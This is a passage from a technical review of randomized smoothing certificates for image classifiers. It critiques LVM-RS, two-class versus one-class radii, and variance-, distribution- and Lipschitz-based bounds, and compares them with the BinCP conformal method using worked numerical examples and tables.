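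Delattre, Araujo and colleagues add a second control, a generalized sparsemax whose outputs sum to a chosen total r instead of 1. On CIFAR-10 they tried totals from 0.1 to 5 and found that each gave a different balance between accuracy at small and large radii. This control is another form of temperature, because replacing 1 with r in the steps above gives exactly r times the sparsemax scores at temperature r.

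### What softening costs

The drawback of softness is simplest to show with the normal score X from earlier sections, which has mean 1/2 + m and standard deviation s. We can replace the hard cut at 1/2 with the S-shaped curve Φ((X − 1/2)/w), where the width w sets the softness and w = 0 gives the vote.

The value of the curve is the probability that an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation w falls below X − 1/2. Averaging over the noise in X therefore combines two independent normal variables, whose variances add. The average is Φ(m/√(s² + w²)), and the exact one-class radius is

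σm/√(s² + w²).

This is largest at w = 0. The next table uses m = 0.05 and s = 0.02. Its last column shows the certified radius for a typical sample of 10,000 copies at α = 0.001, using Clopper–Pearson for the votes and empirical Bernstein for the rest.

| Width w | Average output | Variance | Exact radius | Radius from 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (votes) | 0.994 | 0.0062 | 2.50σ | 2.36σ |
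| 0.02 | 0.961 | 0.0070 | 1.77σ | 1.71σ |
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 0.0098 | 0.93σ | 0.91σ |
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 0.0048 | 0.49σ | 0.48σ |
| 0.4 | 0.550 | 0.0004 | 0.12σ | 0.12σ |

Softening lowers the average at every step, but the variance rises at first. The votes hardly vary because they are nearly unanimous, and a slightly soft curve turns many identical votes into different numbers below 1. The variance drops below that of the votes only when the curve is several times wider than the spread of the score, and most of the radius has been lost by then. At a width of 0.4, the curve has a slope of about 1 at the threshold, so the last row is almost the same as averaging the raw score.

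### How softening can pay

Softening can offset its own drawback by reducing sampling error, or by raising the average score if the network has low confidence on the copies it gets wrong.

The first gain, from reducing sampling error, is small. With 100,000 copies, sampling error lowers the radius from votes by 0.012σ to 0.036σ when the class wins between half and 99% of the votes. With 10,000 copies, the loss is 0.04σ to 0.11σ. If softening reduces the exact radius by more than this loss, it cannot give a larger certified radius than votes do, even if it removes sampling error completely.

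A higher average score can make the certified radius much larger. In the two-class example, the class scores 0.95 on the copies it wins and 0.40 on the copies it loses. In logits, it leads by 2.94 on a won copy and trails by 0.41 on a lost one. The table shows the exact one-class radius at different softmax temperatures for an image where the class wins 60% of copies and another where it wins 99%.

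| Temperature | 60% of copies won | 99% of copies won |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.25σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.1 | 0.27σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.35 | 0.51σ | **2.42σ** |
| 0.8 | **0.63σ** | 1.87σ |
| 1 | 0.61σ | 1.59σ |
| 2 | 0.43σ | 0.88σ |
| 5 | 0.20σ | 0.36σ |

The best temperature is about 0.8 for the first image and 0.35 for the second. For the second image, averaging scores at a temperature of 1 gives a radius almost a third smaller than voting does, but averaging at 0.35 gives a slightly larger radius than voting. A poor result for plain softmax scores therefore doesn't mean that soft scores will do poorly at other temperatures.

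At low temperatures, only copies close to the border between the classes have scores much different from 0 or 1. Softening slightly lowers the score of each narrow win and raises the score of each narrow loss, so a slight softening raises the average if narrow losses outnumber narrow wins, as in the table, where every loss is narrow and every win is wide. For a normally distributed score whose mean is above the threshold, narrow wins are always more common than equally narrow losses, which is why softening always reduced the radius in the previous example.

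Experiments are needed to determine which pattern real networks follow, and the answer may differ from image to image. With more than two classes, the answer also depends on how softening changes the runner-up's average.

### Choosing the map for each image

Since the best temperature varies, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues choose one separately for each image. Their procedure is called Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing, or LVM-RS:

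1. Run the network on a pilot sample of n₀ noisy copies and store the logits.
2. Apply softmax, sparsemax and hardmax to the stored logits at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50. Temperature does not affect the hardmax, so this gives 101 different combinations.
3. For each combination, average the scores and use empirical Bernstein bounds to lower the top class's average and raise those of its rivals. Compute the two-class radius from the results.
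4. Keep the combination with the largest radius.
5. Run the network on n fresh copies, apply the chosen map and temperature, and compute the final class and radius from these copies alone.

The search adds little computing time, since the network runs only once on each copy and the maps are quick to compute. LVM-RS took 7.11 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.10 for ordinary voting, and 7.03 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 6.46.

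The third step is flawed because it allows for sampling error in a pilot of n₀ copies, although the certificate will use n copies. If n₀ is 100 and n is 100,000, the part of the allowance that depends on variance is about 32 times too large, so the search gives too much weight to low variance. Suppose a class scores 0.95 on 90% of copies and 0.40 on the rest. In a typical pilot of 100, the estimated radius is 0.39σ for these scores and 0.26σ for votes, so the procedure chooses the scores. With 100,000 copies and the same bound, the certified radius would be 1.24σ for scores and 1.26σ for votes. The loss is minor in this example, and using the pilot's averages and variances in the bound for n copies would avoid it.

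### The reported gains

The main experiments use the system from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). It passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and then through an ordinary image classifier. Neither network needs retraining. The diffusion model removes all the noise in one step, because removing it gradually takes hundreds of runs per copy and made the classifier less accurate.

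Delattre, Araujo and colleagues reran this system with votes and compared it with LVM-RS. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly and certified at a given radius, using the best of three noise levels. Both papers used 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and radius | Votes, as first published | Votes, rerun | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
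| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 76.7 | 74.41 | 76.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 63.0 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 45.3 | 40.96 | 43.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 32.1 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 38.1 | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29.5 | 25.53 | 27.43 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13.1 | 14.01 | 14.31 |

LVM-RS matched or beat the rerun at every radius, usually by about two points. But in seven of the nine rows it certified fewer images than Carlini and colleagues reported for plain votes. On ImageNet, where they tested 1,000 images, chance could explain part of the difference, since the standard error is about 1.6 points. Chance is a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10, where they used the whole test set. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but that holds only against their own rerun.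 Comparing the last two columns is more informative, because both should use the same networks.

The gains are much larger when the noise level is fixed in advance. Each cell in the next table gives the rerun's percentage first and LVM-RS's second.

| σ | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.3 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.72, 88.49 | 71.15, 72.73 | 79.88, 80.66 | 69.57, 69.84 |
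| 0.5 | 74.11, 79.79 | 60.38, 65.80 | 74.37, 78.18 | 64.56, 66.47 |
| 1 | 48.97, 63.72 | 39.15, 51.23 | 57.06, 66.87 | 49.05, 55.56 |

With σ = 1, LVM-RS certified 12 points more on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.3 and almost 15 points more at radius 0, but that noise level is too high for such small radii. Anyone who wanted a radius of 0.3 would choose σ = 0.25, where the gain is 1.6 points.

A second network, a ResNet from Salman and colleagues, showed a similar pattern on ImageNet. LVM-RS raised its result from 74.49% to 76.77% at radius 0.14, but only from 51.24% to 51.39% at radius 0.7.

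### Softness or the runner-up?

LVM-RS differs from ordinary voting in its radius formula as well as its maps. It uses the two-class radius, while most work on smoothing uses the one-class radius. In 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* still calls the one-class radius a standard simplification. If the rerun also used the one-class radius, LVM-RS gets credit for a better formula that would have improved the voting results too.

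The paper does not make clear which radius the rerun used. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues write that the certified accuracies in the comparison come from the two-class radius, and this may apply to both methods. Other evidence suggests that the rerun used the one-class radius for votes. Carlini and colleagues computed their radius by the method of Cohen and colleagues, which uses only the top class. The rerun kept their Clopper–Pearson bound, and Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, in a later paper with the same first author, pair that bound with the one-class radius when describing standard practice. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues themselves criticize the one-class radius as a poor choice for this system.

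The gains are also too large for reduced sampling error to explain, which suggests that the formula matters. At σ = 1, a one-class radius of 0.3 requires about 62% of the votes, and sampling error in 100,000 votes reduces the radius there by about 0.012. Between radii of 0.25 and 0.3, the rerun's percentage falls by 1.6 points, so regaining that 0.012 would add only about 0.4 points, compared with the reported gain of 12 points.

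The two-class radius could produce a gain of this size without soft scores. At σ = 1, a class with 50% of the votes has no one-class certificate, but if no rival has more than 27%, its two-class radius is 0.31. At radius 0, the two-class formula requires only a clear lead instead of a majority, which is consistent with the gain of almost 15 points there.

The paper's comparison of the two formulas on ImageNet is unreliable in its absolute values, but it shows the same dependence on noise, with no gap at σ = 0.25 and a wide one at σ = 0.5. The gains from LVM-RS on ImageNet follow this pattern, with under one point at σ = 0.25 and up to almost ten at σ = 1. Voráček's comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 supports this independently, because it used votes throughout and the two-class procedure still raised the average radius by 22%.

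The best direct evidence on softness is a plot for a single ImageNet image at σ = 1. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues compared softmax, sparsemax and hardmax on this image, using the same formula, the same bound and 10,000 copies for each. At some temperatures, softmax and sparsemax gave larger radii than hardmax, but all the radii were between about 1.10 and 1.15. The comparison also slightly favours softness because it uses empirical Bernstein for the hardmax votes, for which Clopper–Pearson would have given a radius about 0.02 larger.

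The plot shows only one image, which may not represent the average, but the effect in it is far too small to explain a gain of 12 points. Most of the gain at high noise therefore probably comes from the formula. The two-point gain on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 is more likely to come from softness. It occurs at σ = 0.25, where the choice of formula made no difference on ImageNet, and removing sampling error would explain only about half a point of it. Applying the two-class radius to votes with Clopper–Pearson on the same images would separate the effect of softness from that of the formula, but the paper does not include this experiment.

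### Errors in the bounds

Some of the reported LVM-RS certificates exceed what the described procedure can give. With 10,000 copies, the empirical Bernstein bound allows a radius of at most 2.92σ, even if every copy gives the top class a score of 1. The limit is therefore 1.46 at σ = 0.5 and 2.92 at σ = 1, but LVM-RS is reported to certify 36.04% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and 14.31% at radius 3 with σ = 1.

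The experiment must therefore have used a different bound for at least some images. It may have switched to Clopper–Pearson whenever the pilot run selected the hardmax. This would be legitimate, since that bound allows radii up to 3.2σ. It would also explain why LVM-RS and the rerun have identical results at radius 1.5.

Another problem with the published pseudocode is that it subtracts the allowance for sampling error from every class's average, even though the runner-up's needs an upper bound. Subtracting the allowance there would make the runner-up look weaker than the sample supports and inflate the radius. This is probably a misprint, because the main text adds the allowance for the runner-up.

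LVM-RS also gives each class's bound the full risk α, without the Bonferroni correction that Delattre, Caillon and colleagues later called for. A milder correction is not clearly valid here, because LVM-RS uses the same copies to pick the top class and to measure its average. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 copies, the Bonferroni correction would lower a typical radius by less than 0.01σ, so it hardly affects the reported gains. On ImageNet it would matter more for nearly unanimous images, lowering their largest possible radius from 2.92σ to 2.71σ.

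### When the choice depends on the input

A more serious weakness is that the certificate does not cover the step that chooses the map, and altering the image may change that choice.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the choice depends on the input, and they state the guarantee only for the classifier chosen at the original image. The guarantee is correct as stated, but a user who runs LVM-RS on each new image needs a guarantee for the whole procedure. The percentages reported for LVM-RS are therefore not certified accuracies in the usual sense.

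A certificate would be false only if the altered image led to a different map and got a different class under that map. This may be rare, since different maps usually agree on the class. The paper reports no attacks designed to find such cases.

The best noise level σ also varies between images, and choosing it separately for each image breaks the standard proof in the same way. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that if the chosen σ is constant within a distance R₁ of an image, and the classifier with that σ has a certified radius of R₂ there, then the answer of the whole procedure cannot change within the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

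The combined guarantee holds because, at any altered image within both distances, the procedure chooses the same noise level as before and so runs the same classifier that the certificate covers. This argument doesn't rely on anything specific to noise levels, so it also applies to maps and temperatures. If the two distances are estimated from samples, with probabilities β and α of being wrong, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most α + β.

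Sun and colleagues meet the condition by smoothing the choice as well:

1. For each training image, estimate the certified radius at several noise levels, using 100 noisy copies per level, and record the best level.
2. Train a second network to predict that level from the image.
3. When a new image arrives, run this second network on many noisy copies and take the level with the most votes. Its vote share gives the distance R₁ within which the choice cannot change.
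4. Run the ordinary voting procedure with the chosen level to get the class and R₂, and report the smaller of the two distances.

Like LVM-RS, this method favours the option with the largest estimated radius, but it uses those estimates only to create training labels. At test time, a smoothed classifier with its own certificate chooses the option. The method divides the risk equally between the two certificates.

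The extra stage adds about 60% to the computation. Compared with earlier methods for input-dependent noise, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. Some of the earlier methods met the condition by storing a region around each test image and fixing one noise level within it. Their predictions therefore depended on which images had come before, and they could not process images in parallel.

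LVM-RS has no counterpart to R₁. Many of its 101 combinations differ only slightly in temperature, so the estimated radii of the leading candidates will likely often be almost equal. A tiny change to the image or a new pilot sample could change the choice. Even with an infinitely large pilot, the choice would probably stay constant only over a short distance, and the final radius could not exceed that distance. A smoothed selector with two or three widely spaced temperatures would be more likely to have a useful R₁.

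One could also report the smallest radius among all the combinations, provided that they all return the same class at the original image and their bounds hold simultaneously. Every combination gives the same answer within that distance, so it would not matter which one the procedure chose. This radius would be close to zero with LVM-RS's range of temperatures. At a temperature of 50, softmax turns logits of 1.0, 0.6 and 0 into scores of 0.336, 0.334 and 0.330. Even if the logits never varied, the two-class radius would be only 0.004σ.

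The simplest repair is still to fix one map and one temperature in advance, which requires no second network and adds no risk. They can be chosen using a separate set of images. No single temperature is best for every image, but in the two-image example, a temperature of 0.35 gives both images a larger radius than votes do.

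## Can a certificate use more than the average score?

The smoothing procedure computes a score for every noisy copy but keeps only the mean. The certificate is therefore the same for a steady score as for one that is always 0 or 1 with the same mean. For the normally distributed score from earlier sections, with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.02, this limits the radius to 0.126σ. A handful of copies would be enough to rule out a 0-or-1 score, because all their scores would be close to 0.55.

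More information about the score can rule out such worst cases and give a larger radius. Researchers have tried adding the distribution of the scores, their variance and the network's Lipschitz constant.

### A vote at every threshold

Kumar and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores. A score of 0.7 exceeds 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. So if p_t is the share of noisy copies that score at least t, the average score is the average of p_t over all thresholds, which is the integral of p_t from t = 0 to t = 1.

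Each p_t is an ordinary vote share, so the usual limit applies to it. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, it is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) − ‖δ‖/σ). Adding up these limits gives a limit on the average. With thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < t_k and t₀ = 0, the average after the shift is at least

Σ_j (t_j − t_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{t_j}) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Using finitely many thresholds amounts to rounding every score down to the nearest threshold, so the limit stays valid. The limit falls steadily as the shift grows, and a binary search finds the distance at which it reaches 1/2.

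No larger radius is valid if only the distribution of scores is known. The worst case for each threshold is a plane perpendicular to the shift. These planes are parallel, so a single function that descends in steps along the shift is the worst case for all thresholds at once.

For the normal score, p_t is Φ((0.55 − t)/0.02). Subtracting ‖δ‖/σ inside Φ has the same effect as lowering the mean by 0.02‖δ‖/σ, so the lower bound on the average is 0.55 − 0.02‖δ‖/σ. This bound reaches 1/2 at ‖δ‖ = 2.5σ, which is the true distance to the boundary and 20 times the radius certified from the average alone.

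The distribution of scores also helps when the votes are split. In the earlier example of a class that scores 0.95 on 60% of copies and 0.40 on the rest, every copy passes the thresholds up to 0.40, and 60% pass those between 0.40 and 0.95. The lower limit on the average score is then 0.40 + 0.55Φ(0.25 − ‖δ‖/σ), which gives a radius of 1.16σ, compared with 0.25σ from counting votes and 0.61σ from the average alone.

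### What the distribution costs in samples

In practice, one has to estimate the shares p_t from n noisy copies. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the observed shares at all thresholds are within

√(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of the true ones. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.0062. Because the inequality covers every threshold at once, it is legitimate to choose the thresholds after seeing the scores. Kumar and colleagues place them so that each interval contains the same number of scores.

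This allowance greatly reduces the certified radius for steady scores. In the normal example, every sampled score is above about 0.46, so the observed share at all lower thresholds is 1. The inequality lowers that share to 0.9938, which corresponds to a vote-based radius of only 2.5σ. These low thresholds make up most of the sum, so a typical sample of 100,000 copies certifies about 0.95σ instead of 2.5σ. Reaching 2σ would take several billion copies. A score that always equals 0.55 has an unlimited exact radius but a certified radius of only 1.17σ.

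Clopper–Pearson bounds would waste less because they are much tighter for shares near 1. One could use a pilot batch to choose 35 thresholds between 0.45 and 0.62, then compute a Clopper–Pearson bound at each, splitting the risk equally among them. With 100,000 copies, this would raise the radius for the normal score to about 1.7σ.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with 100,000 copies per image. They report a significant improvement over the average alone on both datasets, for instance at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, but they give the results only as curves. The baseline used Hoeffding's bound, which might have handicapped it, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the baseline's sampling allowance set to zero. The baseline still mostly stayed below the new method. This is good evidence that real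 score distributions contain useful information that the average omits. The comparison did not include votes, so it does not show an advantage over them.

Kumar and colleagues also apply the method to a class's lead over its strongest rival, a number between −1 and 1 measured on each copy. This can certify a class whose average score is below 1/2, because the class keeps the highest average score as long as its average lead stays positive. In the earlier example, one class always scores 0.3 and each of its 700 rivals scores 0.001. The lead is always 0.299, so the exact radius is unlimited, compared with 1.28σ from the averages.

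However, this version can miss a winner. In the earlier example with cat, fox and truck, cat has the highest average but trails by 0.10 on every copy.

### A limit from the variance

A less detailed description of the scores, their mean and variance, also rules out the coin toss. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, developed a certificate from these two numbers for models that make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel. Suppose the score has mean p and variance V at the original input. They then solve this problem:

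- Minimize the average of h at the shifted input, over all real-valued functions h.
- At the original input, h must have a mean of at least p and a variance of at most V.

They solve it by duality, but there is a shorter route to the same answer. Let w be the likelihood of a noisy copy after the shift divided by its likelihood before. The average of h after the shift equals the average of h times w before it. Since w has mean 1, the change in the average is the covariance of h and w, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at least −√(V · Var(w)). For Gaussian noise, Var(w) is e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1. The average after the shift is therefore at least

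p − √(V(e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1)).

With margin m = p − 1/2, this stays above 1/2 for every shift shorter than

σ√(ln(1 + m²/V)).

The paper's printed theorem has m where its proof has m². Since m is at most 1/2, leaving out the square would overstate the radius.

For the normal score, m²/V is 6.25 and the radius is 1.41σ. This is 11 times the radius from the average alone but well below the true distance of 2.5σ. The radius grows slowly as the variance falls. Halving the score's standard deviation to 0.01 doubles the true distance to 5σ but raises the variance-based radius only to 1.81σ.

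The variance-based certificate gives a smaller radius than it could because it doesn't use the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. Its worst-case function decreases linearly with w, so it falls far below 0 on noisy copies that lie a long way along the shift. At the Bernoulli ceiling, where the variance provides no extra information, the radius is smaller than the one from the average alone. For example, it is 1.01σ instead of 1.28σ when p = 0.9 and V = 0.09. For small margins, the variance-based radius is larger when the standard deviation is below about 0.40.

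Schuchardt and colleagues calculated how the Gaussian version of their variance-based certificate compares with one based on votes, assuming the scores have the largest variance their mean allows. Votes did better when nearly every copy had the right class but the confidence was modest. The variance-based certificate did better when some copies had the wrong class but the right ones had high confidence. The team did not use the Gaussian version in their experiments.

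They designed the method for binary data, where the noise flips bits. If each bit flips with probability θ, every bit that an attacker changes uses up

ln((1 − θ)²/θ + θ²/(1 − θ))

of a budget of ln(1 + m²/V). A score with the mean and variance of the normal example has a budget of 1.98, which covers one changed bit at θ = 0.2 and 12 at θ = 0.4. The attraction here is speed. Existing certificates took exponentially longer as the number of different flip probabilities grew, while this one takes linear time.

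On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, their complete system raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over ordinary smoothing in some cases. But the system also applied different noise to different parts of the graph, and they attribute the gain at least partly to that. We can therefore learn little from this result about what the variance contributes by itself.

With a finite sample, the certificate needs a lower bound on the mean and an upper bound on the variance. Schuchardt and colleagues get both from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which again allows for 0.6% of unseen scores at 0 or 1. For the normal score, this makes the upper bound on the variance almost nine times the true value, and the certified radius with 100,000 copies is 0.69σ. Splitting the risk equally between Maurer and Pontil's bound on the standard deviation and an empirical Bernstein bound on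 the mean raises the radius to 1.10σ.

### A known Lipschitz constant

A score with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump from 1 to 0 at a plane. It needs a ramp at least 1/L wide, and Delattre, Araujo and colleagues work out what this implies for the average. They allow the scores to add up to a total r instead of 1, so one class's score lies between 0 and r. The slope of its average is then at most

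L · erf(r/(2√2 Lσ)),

where erf is the error function. The error function here equals the probability that normal noise of standard deviation σ stays within r/(2L) of zero. The worst case is a ramp that rises from 0 to r with slope L and is centred on the input. Only noisy copies that land on the ramp contribute to the slope of the average, so the slope is L times their share.

The combined limit approaches 0.40r/σ, the limit from smoothing alone, when L is very large, because few copies land on the ramp. As L becomes small, almost all copies land on the ramp and the combined limit approaches L. It is always lower than both separate limits, and the relative gain is largest when those two are equal, at σ = r/(L√(2π)). The combined limit is then 0.79L, which is 21% lower and makes the radius about 26% larger.

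Dividing the margin by the slope limit gives a one-class radius. In the normal example, with L = 0.04, σ = 0.5 and r = 1, the ramp is 25 units wide and nearly every copy falls on it. The margin is 0.05, so the radius is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, or 2.5σ, which equals the true distance. The radius comes entirely from the Lipschitz constant, because smoothing does not lower the slope limit here.

When there are several classes, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues use an older formula that divides the top class's lead by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The smoothed list's constant is at most L · erf(r/(2Lσ)). They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. They set r = 3 and chose σ ≈ 0.34 to make the two separate limits equal. The table gives the percentage of images that were classified correctly and certified.

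| Radius | Lipschitz constant, no smoothing | Smoothing only | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40 | 47.9 | 52.56 |
| 0.19 | 33.57 | 31.99 | 46.17 |
| 0.25 | 27.18 | 28.17 | 39.09 |
| 0.28 | 24.59 | 27.86 | 35.08 |
| 0.42 | 13.65 | 6.42 | 21.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.15 | 0.0 | 13.53 |

At a radius of 0.25, the combined limit certified 39.09% of images, compared with 27.18% for the unsmoothed network and 28.17% for smoothing alone. The theorem can explain a gain of at most about 4 points over smoothing alone. If both smoothing columns used the same averaged scores, each combined radius is 1.27 times the radius from smoothing alone. The combined limit at 0.25 should then certify the same share of images as smoothing alone at about 0.20, which cannot exceed the 31.99% reported for smoothing alone at 0.19. The combined result at 0.28 is too high for the same reason. Either the two columns used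 different settings or some figures are wrong.

The "smoothing only" column uses the weaker certificate, with one slope limit for all averages, instead of the Φ⁻¹ formula used in ordinary randomized smoothing. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues caution that the better results do not make random methods inherently superior to deterministic ones. The smoothed versions needed 10,000 copies and 0.9 seconds per image, while the unsmoothed network needed 0.004 seconds.

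### Combining the Lipschitz constant with Φ⁻¹

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues later extended the idea to the standard formula. With no limit on L, Φ⁻¹ of the average score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. With a finite L and scores between 0 and 1, the worst function is again a ramp, now placed so that its average equals the observed p. If it starts at s₀ and ends at s₀ + 1/L, the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the average is at most

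L[Φ_σ(s₀ + 1/L) − Φ_σ(s₀)] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where Φ_σ is the distribution function of normal noise with standard deviation σ. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a noisy copy lands on the ramp. The theorem takes the largest value of this limit within a distance ρ of the input, and Φ⁻¹(p) divided by it gives the one-class radius.

For the normal score, the limit at the input is 0.101 instead of 1/σ = 2, so the radius is 1.24 instead of 0.063. The gain disappears as p approaches 1.

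The experiment used LiResNet on CIFAR-10, with smoothing noise of 0.12. The new radius brought the certified accuracy closer to the network's accuracy under actual attacks. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues present this as an explanation of the gap between certificates and attacks, not as a guarantee, because the calculation involves two approximations. They set ρ to zero, which checks the slope only at the input itself, and they used their local estimates of L, which are not upper bounds. Even an exact local constant would not give a guarantee, because the theorem needs L to hold wherever noisy copies of the input may land.

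They note, too, that their attacks did not target the smoothed classifier directly and probably made it look slightly more robust than it is.

With an L proven for all inputs, a valid certificate would be simple to compute. The average of the worst function falls to 1/2 when the input reaches the middle of the ramp, so the radius is the distance from the input to that point. For the LiResNet trained with the most noise, the proven limit on L is 6. At σ = 0.12, this would enlarge the standard one-class radius by at most about 8%, compared with 13% for the estimated constant of 4.8. At σ = 0.5, the gain would be under 1%. For ResNet-110, whose proven limit is far higher, the gain would be practically zero.

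### Information and samples

The next table compares the certificates on the normal score and on the score that is 0.95 on 60% of copies and 0.40 on the rest. The sampled radii are for a typical batch of 100,000 copies with α = 0.001. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for the distribution and Maurer and Pontil's bound for the variance.

| Information used | Normal, exact | Normal, sampled | 0.95 or 0.40, exact | 0.95 or 0.40, sampled |
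|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.13σ | 0.12σ | 0.61σ | 0.60σ |
| Distribution | 2.50σ | 0.95σ | 1.16σ | 0.98σ |
| Average and variance | 1.41σ | 1.10σ | 0.74σ | 0.71σ |
| Average and Lipschitz constant | 2.50σ | 2.48σ | – | – |
| Votes | 2.50σ | 2.46σ | 0.25σ | 0.24σ |

When the score's distribution is known exactly, it always gives at least as large a radius as the mean and variance, because they only summarize it. When these quantities are estimated from samples, the order reverses for the normal score, because the distribution certificate needs accurate shares at every threshold. Using the Lipschitz constant requires almost no extra samples, since only the average has to be estimated and a small error in it shortens the radius only slightly. But the constant has to come from the network's design, and the score that takes only two values has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps between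 them.

Using the scores' distribution or variance requires no extra network runs or special architecture. Certificates based on either, like those based on the average alone, apply to the classifier that returns the class with the highest average score. One can therefore compute all of these radii for an image and report the largest, provided that the failure probabilities of the separate bounds add up to no more than α. This comparison cannot include the radius from votes, which applies to a different classifier.

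## When is it better to keep the threshold?

The comparisons so far mostly cut scores at 1/2 and used one network whose scores were available. The case for votes is stronger if one can move the threshold or average several networks before applying it. Some models also return only labels or text, so there are no scores to average.

### A threshold set by calibration

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%. It computes the score of the true label for each example in a calibration set, which the network did not train on, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new input, it returns every label whose score reaches the cutoff. The guarantee requires the new input to come from the same source as the calibration examples, so an attacker who alters the input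 can break it. Robust versions restore the guarantee for all changes up to a radius r, but they return larger sets.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, do this with votes. Their method, BinCP, cuts every noisy score at a threshold τ, which need not be 1/2:

1. Run the network on noisy copies of each calibration image and record the scores of the true label.
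2. Fix a share p, for example 0.6. Find the highest τ for which about 90% of the calibration images have at least a share p of their copies scoring τ or more.
3. Lower the required share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. For a new image, which an attacker may have altered, return every label that reaches τ on at least this lower share of copies.

With p = 0.6 and r = σ, the lower share is 0.23. The true label of an unaltered image passes at 60% with probability 0.9. A change of length r cannot reduce a vote share of 60% below 23%, so a true label that passed at 60% before the attack still passes at 23% after it. The third step depends only on p, r and σ, so the same certificate applies to every image. Earlier methods computed at least one certificate for each calibration or test image.

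The main comparison is with CAS, an earlier method that bounds the average score using the whole distribution of scores, much as Kumar and colleagues do. Both methods used the same CIFAR-10 networks and 2,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows how many of the ten labels a set contains on average.

| σ | Radius | CAS, 90% coverage | BinCP, 90% coverage | CAS, 95% coverage | BinCP, 95% coverage |
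|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

BinCP keeps its sets small on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, while methods that average scores typically use about 10,000. CAS's sets grow quickly with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet at 90% coverage, CAS returned all 1,000 labels even with 2,000 copies. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski left out the allowance for sampling error, the two methods gave similar sets on ImageNet, so the advantage of votes there comes from a smaller allowance for sampling error, not from a better exact certificate.

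This controlled comparison clearly favors votes over averaged scores, and a comparison of this kind is missing for ordinary certificates. But the paper does not use the tightest available bounds on the average, such as a betting bound, which might narrow the gap.

### Why 150 votes can be enough

In an appendix, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attribute the saving to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for votes. In their example, the score is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the vote share from 100 copies is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound on the average score from 250 copies.

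The votes have the smaller allowance when there are few copies, but the scores do when there are many, because the additive term in the Bernstein bound shrinks as copies are added. At α = 0.001, the allowance with 100 copies is about 0.09 for the votes and 0.22 for the scores, while with 10,000 it is 0.011 for the votes and 0.006 for the scores. One allowance applies to a vote share and the other to an average score, so comparing their sizes isn't enough to tell which method certifies more.

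A better explanation is that the vote share at which BinCP works is adjustable, and sampling error reduces the radius least when that share is near one half. With 150 copies and α = 0.001, the loss is 0.32σ at a share of 0.5, 0.33σ at 0.6 and 0.43σ at 0.9. At p = 0.6, BinCP therefore loses close to the minimum radius, although the votes' variance is near its maximum.

A movable threshold can also be used with scores on any scale. BinCP accepts raw logits, which are unbounded, while the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds require scores with upper and lower limits. In the experiments, though, softmax scores gave smaller sets than logits. BinCP also works better when the network's scores under noise are poor. When the network was trained with σ = 0.12 but the smoothing used σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels even at a radius of 0.06, while BinCP returned 4.9 on average.

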